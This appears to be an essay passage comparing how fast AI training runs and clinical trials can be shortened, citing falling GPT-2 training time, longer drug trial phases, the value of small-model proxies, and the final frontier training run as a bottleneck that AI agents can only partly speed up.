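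A training run and a clinical trial both take physical time, but researchers have had far more success shortening training runs. The time to train a model to GPT-2's level fell about 700-fold in seven years, though faster chips may have helped. Over a longer period, clinical trials seem to have become slower. The article on orphan diseases says that Phases I to III used to take about 6.5 years on average, while its figures for 2011–2020 add up to 9.2 years. The two averages may cover different kinds of drug, but they give no sign of a speed-up.

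One reason is that a training run is software. An agent that rewrites the code changes how long the experiment itself takes, whereas an agent that improves the software used with a cell culture can change only the steps before and after the cells grow. Researchers can also save a half-trained model, copy it exactly, and continue each copy with a different method, while a clinical trial needs many patients to average out the differences between them. Amodei makes a similar comparison with neuroscience, where experiments on biological neural networks often require cutting into an animal's brain.

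Machine-learning researchers also have better substitutes for the full-size experiment than drug researchers do. Small language models are the same kind of object as large ones, and their results often follow a curve that researchers can extend to larger models. Mice and cultured cells differ from people in ways no simple curve describes. Substitutes can mislead in both fields, though. Misleading small runs, like those behind OpenAI's 2020 advice on model size, waste compute, while a drug that works only in mice can take up years of trials.

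The final training run of a frontier model is the closest thing in AI research to a Phase III trial. It can take months, and it is the only full test of whether methods from smaller runs still work together at that size. Agents can help a company start the run with fewer mistakes and faster code, but if the run fails near the end, the company has to repeat at least part of it. To do several runs at once, the company would need more chips, and chip factories and data centres take years to build.
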